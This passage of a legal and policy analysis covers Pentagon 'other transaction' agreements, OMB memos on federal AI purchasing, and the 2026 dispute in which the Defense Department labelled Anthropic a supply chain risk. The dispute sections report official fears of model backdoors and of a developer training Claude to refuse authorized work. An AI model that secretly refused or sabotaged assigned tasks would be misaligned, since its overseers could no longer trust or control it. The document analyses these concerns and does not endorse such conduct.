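The 2021 total includes $3.4 billion for the Army's response to COVID-19. Even after the growth, the 2023 OT total was less than 4% of the $456.0 billion the department spent on contracts that year.

The administration wants the department to use OTs more. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for many software projects, and in April the president ordered a preference for them. But GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by that December. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* puts OT awards by all federal agencies at $18.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, slightly less than the year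 before.

### What GAO found about tracking and production

GAO's 2025 review found that the department does not know how many of its prototypes lead to production. The department tracks production OTs in the federal contracting database, but has no reliable way to identify FAR contracts that follow from a prototype OT. Its report to Congress for fiscal year 2023 listed 48 such contracts. GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts and that most of the others were OTs.

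The department also has trouble identifying who does the work. About half of its prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies and universities organized around a technology. A management organization runs each consortium and passes the money to members. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 395 of 2,431 relevant records listed the management organization as if it had done the work. If an AI developer worked under such an agreement, the public record might not name the developer.

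GAO recommended that the department track follow-on FAR contracts and report fully on consortium members. The department agreed with both recommendations, which GAO lists as open.

The review also looked at 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTs. Ten had switched or planned to switch to FAR contracts for production without using the follow-on authority. Two planned to use that authority, two expected to deliver through prototype OTs alone, and four had not decided. Officials often preferred FAR contracts because they give the government more information about costs and the right to end the contract unilaterally. Some OTs let the company withdraw without the government's consent.

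These programs are an imperfect guide to AI because most involve missiles, satellites and other hardware. Officials told GAO that existing commercial products are less risky and may be better candidates for production OTs. A frontier model is therefore more likely than a missile to stay outside the FAR after the prototype.

### Who can challenge an OT

A company that loses a competition for an OT is less likely to get a review than one that loses a competition for a FAR contract. GAO does not normally review OT awards, because they are not procurement contracts. It considers only whether the agency had the authority to use an OT, and a company generally has to raise that objection before proposals are due.

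Even this narrow review can stop a large award. In *Oracle America* (2018), GAO upheld a protest against a follow-on production OT for moving military computer systems to the cloud. The Army had awarded it to REAN Cloud, originally for up to $950 million. GAO concluded that the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and that REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype. Congress has since weakened part of that objection with a 2022 amendment that lets the department make a follow-on award even if the request for proposals did not mention one.

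Courts have disagreed about their own role. The Court of Federal Claims hears protests "in connection with a procurement," so its judges have to decide whether that phrase covers an OT:

- In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. United States* (2019), SpaceX challenged Air Force OTs that helped its competitors develop rockets. The court held that it could not hear the case, because the agreements were separate from the Air Force's later purchase of launch services. It sent the case to a federal district court in California.
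- In *MD Helicopters v. United States* (2020), a district court in Arizona declined to hear a challenge to an Army OT for a prototype aircraft. It reasoned that the OT *was* connected with a planned procurement, so the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.
- In *Hydraulics International v. United States* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims agreed to hear a protest over a prototype OT that could lead to follow-on production. The company lost on the merits.

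Under the reasoning in *Hydraulics International*, a developer that lost the helicopter maintenance competition could probably sue. But judges of the Court of Federal Claims do not have to follow one another's decisions, and the Federal Circuit does not appear to have settled the question.

MITRE has asked the Defense Department to reduce the risk of protests by rescinding a regulation that limits the use of OTs and gives companies grounds to protest, according to ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Calls for Reform of OT Rules*. Rescinding it would make OTs faster and more predictable, but would also remove one of the few outside checks on the department's choice of an OT over a FAR contract.

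### The case for the authority and the case against it

Supporters value OTs mainly for speed and access to new suppliers. An official told GAO that companies typically take one to two months to submit a proposal for an OT, compared with three to six months for a FAR contract. The Space Force estimated that it saved two to three months choosing companies for a missile-warning software project. But the department's guide calls it a myth that OTs are always faster, because the two sides have to negotiate every term.

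The evidence on new suppliers is mixed. In four consortia that GAO examined, at least 80% of the members were nontraditional, and officials credited such companies with important contributions in lasers, materials and software. But traditional contractors led most of the weapon programs in the review. The department also cannot say how much of the $59 billion spent on agreements with significant nontraditional participation went to nontraditional companies.

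Access to the department is a weaker reason for frontier developers to use an OT than for a start-up that has never sold to an agency, because their products are already available to the department through the Schedule. An OT does give them the chance to work out an unfamiliar military use directly with the department before either side commits to a large purchase.

Gledhill (2026), in *The Pentagon Has Gone Too Far In Using Other Transaction Authority (OTA)*, argues that the Pentagon uses OTs to buy major weapons while avoiding rules on competition and cost transparency, and wants Congress to narrow the authority. GAO's findings support the concern about transparency but are less clear on competition, because the law requires competitive procedures for prototype awards where practicable and allows a follow-on award without new competition only if the prototype award used them. Even so, one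 small competition can decide who receives a much larger award.

OTs also depend heavily on the skill of the officials who negotiate them. One part of the department told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTs because it lacked experienced staff. An agreements officer negotiating with a frontier developer would need to know enough about AI to ask for useful safety terms, because no standard clause would supply them.

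### Other agencies

The authority began with NASA in 1958, and only agencies that Congress has authorized can use it, according to Federal News Network's *The case for innovation* (2018). GovSpend reports that the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services also sign OTs. Each agency's statute sets its own limits. HHS uses OTs mainly for medical research and protection against health emergencies, so its authority would not be an obvious way to buy a general chatbot for its staff.

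## Which legal obligations remain in an other transaction agreement, and who sets the rest

An OT contains no FAR clauses, and laws written only for procurement contracts don't apply to it. Laws on fraud, exports and government spending still do. Whether some bans apply, including section 889, depends on how Congress worded them. The two sides negotiate everything else, so an OT requires the developer to test a model only if both sides agree to it.

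### What drops out and what stays

The department's main guidance is the *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), issued by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment. In mid-2026, MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* still listed it as the version in use.

The guide reasons that a law written only for procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements does not cover an OT, while laws on other subjects apply as they would to any business. DARPA's 2026 training slides on OTs list examples of both kinds, and the table combines the two sources:

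| Law or rule | In a defense OT | What it means for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| FAR, DFARS and their clauses | Do not apply | No standard terms on testing, changes, termination or flow-down |
| Cost accounting standards and cost-disclosure law | Do not apply | No need to keep government-style accounts |
| Contract Disputes Act | Does not apply | The parties have to agree on their own way to settle disputes |
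| Criminal law on false claims and statements | Applies | Prosecutors can charge a company that knowingly lies to the department |
| Export controls | Apply | The company may need a license to share some technology abroad |
| Appropriations law | Applies | Officials can spend money only for the purposes Congress set |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Applies to prototype and production OTs | Nobody may leak or improperly obtain a rival's bid |
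| GAO access to records | Required term in prototype and production OTs above $5 million | GAO can examine the company's records; other audits are negotiable |
| Section 889 and similar bans | Depends on the statute | The company may have to avoid certain suppliers |

The department also applies its security rules to OTs. For example, if a project involves controlled unclassified information, officials are supposed to make sure the company follows a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171. A DFARS clause would impose that duty in an ordinary contract, but in an OT the agreements officer has to write it in. The department's leaders can therefore add a requirement to OTs without a FAR clause by telling agreements officers to include it.

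The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a reference for the department's buyers, says that OTs are not "anything goes" instruments, but they come fairly close on AI safety because none of the laws that still apply would require a developer to test a model. A company could be prosecuted for knowingly giving the department false test results, but it would not break any law in the table if it ran no tests and made no claims about them.

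### Bans that depend on their wording

The *Other Transactions Guide* tells officials that OTs must comply with section 889, the Kaspersky ban and the TikTok ban. Section 889 applies partly because its product ban stops agencies from acting to "procure or obtain" the covered Chinese equipment, and those words cover more than purchases under the FAR.

Section 889 reaches prototype OTs, although the use ban is a little harder to apply to them. It stops an agency from entering into "a contract" with a company that uses the equipment, and a company could argue that an OT is not a contract. The guide calls that a myth because an OT, though not a *procurement* contract, has all the legal elements of a contract and either side can enforce it. In August 2020, when the use ban took effect, the department issued separate guidance on applying it to prototype OTs. The guide's general instruction should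 cover production OTs as well.

Whether the DeepSeek ban applies to OTs is less settled. Congress passed the ban more than two years after the department issued the guide, and the department does not appear to have published anything on the question. The ban covers contractors and subcontractors in their work for the department. If an OT is a contract under section 889, the company that signs one is presumably a contractor under the ban too. The best counterargument is that Congress often names OTs expressly when it wants to include them.

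The ban probably reaches OTs, and an agreements officer can remove the doubt by writing the ban into the agreement. It would make no practical difference to OpenAI or Google, which have their own models, but could matter to a start-up that built a prototype on one of DeepSeek's freely downloadable models.

The same reasoning applies to the example testing statute, under which an agency "may buy access to a frontier model" only if the developer has tested it. This restricts the purchase without mentioning any type of contract, so there is a good argument that the statute would cover OTs. The argument would be weak for a law that told officials to put a testing clause in procurement contracts.

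Section 3252 of title 10, a law against sabotage of sensitive defense systems, also lets the department exclude suppliers from OTs that involve national security systems. The guide tells officials to preserve that power. The department invoked the law against Anthropic in 2026.

### Who writes the rest

The agreements officer negotiates the remaining terms. The guide advises officers not to copy earlier agreements and to assume that a practice is permitted if no law, regulation or executive order forbids it. An officer can therefore ask for safety tests. But the guide also encourages officials to keep requirements light to avoid excluding existing commercial technology, and a developer could cite that advice when negotiating against such tests.

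Suppose the Army wanted the example testing clause in its $80 million agreement for a model that finds faults in helicopters. It would have to settle several points that standard clauses cover in an ordinary contract:

- **Payment.** The Army could make the test report a separate milestone and pay $2 million when the developer delivers it. The guide recommends withholding money when an important report does not arrive.
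- **Later changes.** If a new danger came to light after signing, the Army could add another test only with the developer's consent, unless the agreement let it make changes on its own.
- **Subcontractors.** The duty would reach another company's model only if the prime contractor agreed to pass it on.
- **Breach.** The parties would have to decide whether a missed test let the Army end the agreement, recover money or neither.

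A negotiated duty could work better than a standard clause because the Army could fit the tests to the model and tie payment to them. However, the duty would cover only that agreement.

Department policy does not replace such a term. The department's policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," binds commanders and program managers. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, a developer that signs an OT does not take on that duty and has no claim against the department for breaking the policy. The same is true of the department's principles on responsible AI.

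The Secretary of Defense can also change policy without any company's consent. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included a section dismissing earlier thinking on responsible AI as "utopian idealism." He told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. His order bound officials immediately, but it could bind a developer only once the developer signed a contract containing the term. A later secretary could issue a similar memorandum telling officials to ask for safety testing in every AI agreement, including OTs.

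### The 2025 agreements with four developers

Outsiders can learn little about the terms the department has negotiated with frontier developers. In June 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a prototype OT with OpenAI. The next month, in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), it announced agreements with three more companies, each with the same $200 million ceiling. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a task in several steps by itself.

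| Company | Announced form | Planned end | Limits on use made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prototype OT | July 2026 | Uses had to fit OpenAI's usage policies, which barred developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic | Two-year prototype OT | Mid-2027 | Its policy for defense users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| Google | "Contract award" | Not in the announcement | None in the announcement |
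| xAI | "Contract award" | Not in the announcement | None in the announcement |

Google's and xAI's agreements were probably OTs too, since the office announced all four together and called even the two known OTs "contract awards."

The ceiling is the most the department could spend under each agreement. In its June 2025 contract notice, the department reported an initial commitment of just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. The joint announcement in July does not give the sums committed to the other three companies. None of the four agreements appears to be public in full. The available information about OpenAI's limits comes from a company spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

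The spokesperson also said that the project was structured so that it could lead to a follow-on production agreement. The project was due to end in July 2026, and neither side appears to have announced a follow-on. The department still uses OpenAI's models, under a February 2026 deal for its classified network and through ChatGPT Mil. One of these could be the follow-on, but public reports do not identify the legal instrument used for either. There is also no public information about a follow-on for Google or xAI.

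The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic in 2026, according to a D.C. Circuit order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The canceled contracts presumably included the OT.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' platforms, subject to Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, the version of the policy for defense platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still included the two bans in the table.

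These bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. The platform companies had agreed to the policy, so at least some of the limits were in their arrangements with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the $200 million OT also contained them.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

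Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

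Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal notice reached Anthropic the same day.

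### Each side's case

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the uses that worried the company, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports. The Pentagon also objected to giving a supplier any say over operations. Michael said Anthropic had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

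Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

Anthropic's case was partly technical, as Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That answers the Pentagon's first point fairly well, because a promise to obey the law does not prevent surveillance that the law does not cover. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

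No commander would want to call a software company for approval during an operation. That objection to real-time approval is a strong reason to buy from another company, which the department was free to do, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

### Two courts, two results

The department relied on two statutes: section 3252 and a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge them in different courts.

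On August 27, 2026, the California court hearing the section 3252 case ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary." Michael's four-page memorandum had warned of backdoors, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

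The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the active military conflict. The department reaffirmed its decision in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

On September 25 the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

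The courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their results. A developer that cannot alter a deployed model can still train the next version to refuse certain tasks. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, so the risk depends on how well they would detect such a change.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could cause problems for AI safety in general. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the department could describe that training as a supply chain risk if it believes its contract allows those requests.

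The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, despite the ruling in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

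Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because the court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

### The terms OpenAI announced

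Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) describes the terms that OpenAI made public. They resemble Anthropic's, with some differences:

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's announced terms |
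|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI's technology may not direct autonomous weapons; humans remain responsible for the use of force |
| Automated systems | No separate ban | No high-stakes automated systems that track behavior |
| Means of enforcement | The usage policy alone | Cloud networks only, OpenAI's own safeguards, and company staff with security clearances |

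OpenAI said that its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on enforcement, because a company that runs its model only in the cloud and has staff working alongside the users is more likely to notice a forbidden use than one that cannot see the prompts.

The terms on weapons may be weaker. Bloomberg notes that Altman's promise of human responsibility is close to existing Pentagon policy and stops short of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's later statement that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons goes further, but how much further depends on the exact wording, and the company announced only a summary.

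It is also unclear how the department could accept these limits from OpenAI after rejecting similar ones from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI's contract ties the limits to existing law and policy, in which case they would fit an "any lawful use" term. Canadian Lawyer reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands.

The Pentagon had also offered Anthropic a version with some of its own language on surveillance and autonomy. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic turned it down because it thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it judged that necessary. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders can't check whether he was right without the full contract.

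### Limits that either side can drop

An OT can include a developer's limits on the government, such as Anthropic's restrictions, or the government's demands on a developer, such as a testing clause. Either kind lasts only as long as the parties keep it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. OpenAI said in 2025 that all uses under its OT had to comply with a ban on developing or using weapons, but the terms it announced in 2026 ruled out only directing autonomous weapons.

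The department could drop a testing duty just as easily. If officials persuaded a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, their successors under the next secretary could delete the duty in a one-page modification, which the developer would probably be glad to sign. Officials would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments to repeal a FAR clause, but they could remove a term from an unpublished OT without the public learning it had existed.

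The department has plenty of bargaining power to impose a safety duty, but so far it has used that power to remove a developer's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that refuses the department's terms risks more than the loss of one agreement.

OpenAI asked the department to offer OpenAI's own terms to every AI company, which would have made them something like a standard clause for defense AI agreements. There is no public sign that the department did so. The closest it has to a standard AI term is "any lawful use," which Hegseth ordered in January. That term does not require safety tests, though it would not prevent the department from asking for them.

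## Exclusions for national security systems and embedded AI in White House purchasing memos

OMB, the White House's budget office, has issued three memos since April 2025 on how agencies use and buy AI. Like Hegseth's order on "any lawful use," the memos instruct officials and bind a company only when an agency writes their requirements into a contract. All three exclude national security systems. The main purchasing memo also excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. An AI safety clause that copied that memo's scope would exclude both.

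### How a memo reaches a seller

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs "only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no obligations for the public. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

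The rules on political neutrality show how a White House policy gets from the president to a seller:

1. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order behind the "unbiased AI principles."
2. On December 11, 2025, OMB carried out the order in M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It told agencies to put matching terms in new solicitations and orders, and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026.
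3. On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers their instructions.
4. On October 20, a Pentagon memo gave defense buyers templates for solicitations and contracts, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.
5. A contracting officer puts the terms in a contract, and the seller signs it.

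The Pentagon issued its templates more than seven months after OMB's deadline, and contracting officers still have to add the terms to each purchase. Compliance is mandatory under the Pentagon memo, but each part of the department can tailor the wording. If an officer leaves the terms out of an order, a court probably would not treat them as part of it, because OMB supplied no standard clause.

In commercial contracts, the terms must also satisfy section 3307. The president's order can serve as the legal basis for the terms from M-26-04. The terms from M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), have some support from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which directs OMB to ensure that AI contracts align with its guidance.

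In a memo of March 31, 2026, OMB also told agencies to write contracts that require technology sellers in general to disclose prices and usage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*. OMB does not appear to have issued another memo specifically on buying AI since M-26-04.

### What the three memos cover

M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's 2024 memo on buying AI. The current memos differ in scope:

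| | M-25-21 | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How agencies use AI | How agencies buy AI | Truthfulness and neutrality of the LLMs that agencies buy |
| Timing | Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the risk practices | New solicitations and contract extensions from September 30, 2025 | New solicitations and orders after December 11, 2025; expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise |
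| National security systems | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply, but OMB encourages agencies to follow it |
| Intelligence agencies | Exempt from the risk practices | Does not apply | No separate exemption |
| AI embedded in common commercial products | No general exemption | Does not apply | Applies |
| Closest term to safety testing | The agency tests high-impact AI before using it | The contract lets the agency test the AI and describes the seller's own tests | The agency asks for the developer's model, system or data card |

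None of the memos requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities. M-26-04 comes closest to paragraph (b) of the example testing clause, which calls for a summary of test methods and results. Agencies must now request the cards mentioned in M-26-04 whenever they solicit offers for an LLM. Developers often use these cards to describe a model's risks and its scores on standard tests.

But developers write these cards themselves, and OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys from a reseller, the information it gets will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting sellers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

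### Which systems count as national security systems

All three memos use the definition in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). An information system that an agency or its contractor operates is a national security system if it meets any of these conditions:

- It involves intelligence work, making or breaking codes for national security, directing military forces, or equipment built into a weapon as an essential part.
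- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions. This condition leaves out routine administrative and business systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel.
- It is protected at all times by procedures for classified information.

Models that help analysts read intercepted messages or help commanders direct troops are clearly national security systems. A chatbot that Army staff use to draft purchase orders on an unclassified network is not. The hypothetical model for finding faults in Army helicopters is harder to classify. Maintenance looks like logistics, which would put the model outside the definition, but it would be inside if the Army ran it on a classified network. The exception for routine business systems limits only the condition on mission-critical systems, so a payroll system is a national security system if it meets the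 condition on classified information.

The exclusion therefore does not exempt the whole Defense Department, and it covers some systems at civilian agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems, notes that civilian agencies own some of them. It orders a working group to determine which civilian systems belong in the category, so the boundary is evidently not always clear in practice.

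The two memos' national security exclusions also apply at different times. M-25-22 excludes AI that an agency acquires for a national security system, but M-25-21 excludes AI only while an agency uses it in one. Suppose the Navy bought a model for a classified intelligence system and later let office staff use it for ordinary correspondence. M-25-21 would apply to the office work, but the contract might have none of the testing terms that M-25-22 requires.

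### The separate rules for national security

OMB justifies the exclusion by noting that other policies govern AI in these systems, and refers agencies to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and autonomous weapons directive. There is also a practical reason for separate rules: M-25-21 asks agencies to publish information about their use of AI and to consult the public, which would be difficult for a secret intelligence program.

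That justification depends on how good the other policies are. OMB repeated it in M-26-04, four weeks before Hegseth rejected earlier thinking on responsible AI in his AI strategy.

The main policy is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. It covers the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as a whole, as well as other agencies with national security systems. An office chatbot at the Pentagon can therefore fall under both NSPM-11 and the OMB memos. Several of its instructions affect sellers:

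- Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- They must test models for security and performance. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for White House review.
- They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

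The president was clearly willing to use contract terms to control what AI developers do. But the term on disabling a model protects the government's access to it and could work against safety. A developer that found a serious danger in a deployed model could not shut the model off on its own and would need another way to protect users.

NSPM-11 also canceled the Biden administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25, and its associated guidance. That guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which called for AI use to respect human rights, privacy and safety. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), argues that the old policy burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers.

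The replacement rules for AI in national security systems were due by September 3. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, although officials may have issued classified rules. In the 2026 defense act, Congress also requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on evaluating AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

Critics doubt that NSPM-11 fills the gap. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memo gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memo does not settle who decides whether a use is lawful, which was the central issue in the Anthropic dispute. The article adds that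 testing has moved inside the national security agencies. Under the Biden framework, a civilian standards body had tested frontier models with developers' voluntary cooperation.

### When an assistant arrives in office software

The exclusion for embedded AI comes from Congress, which defined an AI system in the Advancing American AI Act to exclude "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded." M-25-22 uses that definition. OMB tells agencies to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities." A word processor that uses AI to correct spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use primarily for its AI would probably be covered.

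This exclusion is hard to apply when a software company adds an assistant to a product that an agency already licenses. Suppose an agency has a three-year license for a word processor, and in the second year an update adds an assistant built on a frontier model. The word processor still has many uses without AI, so it seems to remain exempt. But if most of the staff open it mainly to have the assistant write their letters, OMB's example suggests that it is no longer exempt.

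Whether M-25-22 applies could depend on how the company charges for the assistant. If the agency pays for it as a separate add-on, the add-on looks like a product whose main purpose is AI, and the memo would apply. If the company includes the same assistant in the basic subscription, the exemption is much easier to claim.

Even if the word processor lost its exemption, M-25-22 would not apply until the agency extended the contract or held a new competition. OMB suggests that contracts require notice before a seller adds new AI features, but an agency that bought an ordinary word processor would have had little reason to include that term.

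The other two memos are stricter. Under M-26-04, agencies must ask about LLMs that are "integrated into other software products or services." They should also add the neutrality terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend. M-25-21 also uses the narrow definition of an AI system, but its risk practices apply to "high-impact AI" in any product. If an official relied on the word processor's assistant to decide who got a housing loan, the agency would have to follow those practices.

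The best argument for excluding embedded AI is that it saves work. M-25-22 asks agencies to bring together a team of specialists and test the products on offer, which would be a waste of time for a spelling checker. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes a similar point about agencies' annual lists of their AI uses, calling separate reports on every use of off-the-shelf AI "impracticable."

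The argument is weaker for a general assistant. Congress passed the definition in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI in a word processor usually meant help with spelling and grammar. An assistant built on a frontier model can now do much of what a separate chatbot does, so there is little reason to test the chatbot and exempt the assistant.

### Five purchases

The table applies the memos to five hypothetical purchases, each under a new contract unless noted. "Risk practices" means the tests, impact assessments and other safeguards that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI.

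| Purchase | M-25-21 | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot subscription for a civilian department's office staff | Applies; risk practices only for high-impact uses | Applies | Applies |
| A word processor with an assistant in the basic license | The same | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| A model that an agency switches on under an existing cloud contract | The same | Applies when the agency extends the contract | Should be added where practicable, and before any extension |
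| A tool that a defense intelligence agency uses to analyze intercepted messages | Does not apply | Does not apply | Encouraged only |
| A system that screens applications for federal benefits | Applies, normally with the risk practices | Applies | Applies if the system uses an LLM |

A cloud company could argue that the model is embedded in its platform, which is widely available and does much besides AI, but this seems weak because the agency chooses the model as a separate service. The existing contract is the bigger obstacle, since the agency may be able to start using the model without a new solicitation or order.

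The intelligence tool falls outside M-25-22 both because the buyer is an intelligence agency and because the tool is part of a national security system. If the same agency bought a chatbot for its unclassified press office, M-25-22 still would not apply, but M-26-04 apparently would.

The benefits system faces the strictest rules. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding applications for critical federal benefits. The agency must test the system before use, have someone independent review its impact assessment, monitor the results, and give applicants access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. M-25-22 also requires the contract to ensure compliance with these practices, so the seller may have to help the agency carry them out.

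The agency can avoid the stricter safeguards, however, by running a small pilot, getting a waiver from its chief AI officer, or documenting why the AI is not really a principal basis for the decision. The government's personnel office has taken a similar view of hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office told agencies in August that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need those safeguards. The safeguards for benefits are meant to prevent unfair or mistaken decisions, and would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

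### How much use the exclusions remove

No public count shows how much frontier-model use falls under either exclusion. The annual lists of AI uses leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies can also report 20 common types of use in bulk, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code, which are among the main uses of chatbots.

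The exclusion for national security systems probably removes a small share of users, since most federal employees, including many people at the Pentagon, do office work on unclassified systems. But the exclusion also removes some of the highest-stakes uses, such as intelligence analysis and military planning on classified networks.

The embedded-AI exclusion could affect many more people than the national security exclusion, since nearly every office worker has a word processor. Its effect is limited for now because many of these employees also have a separate chatbot that M-25-22 covers. The exclusion will matter more if agencies drop their chatbot subscriptions and rely on the assistants in their office software. Officials could avoid the problem by leaving the exclusion out of a safety clause, as GSA did in its AI clause.

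The national security exclusion may also do less damage than it first appears to when the duty is to test the model itself. If a developer had to test its public model before selling it to civilian agencies, the Pentagon could learn something from the results about a classified version built on the same model. It would not learn from them what further training had changed, or anything about a model that the developer built only for classified work.

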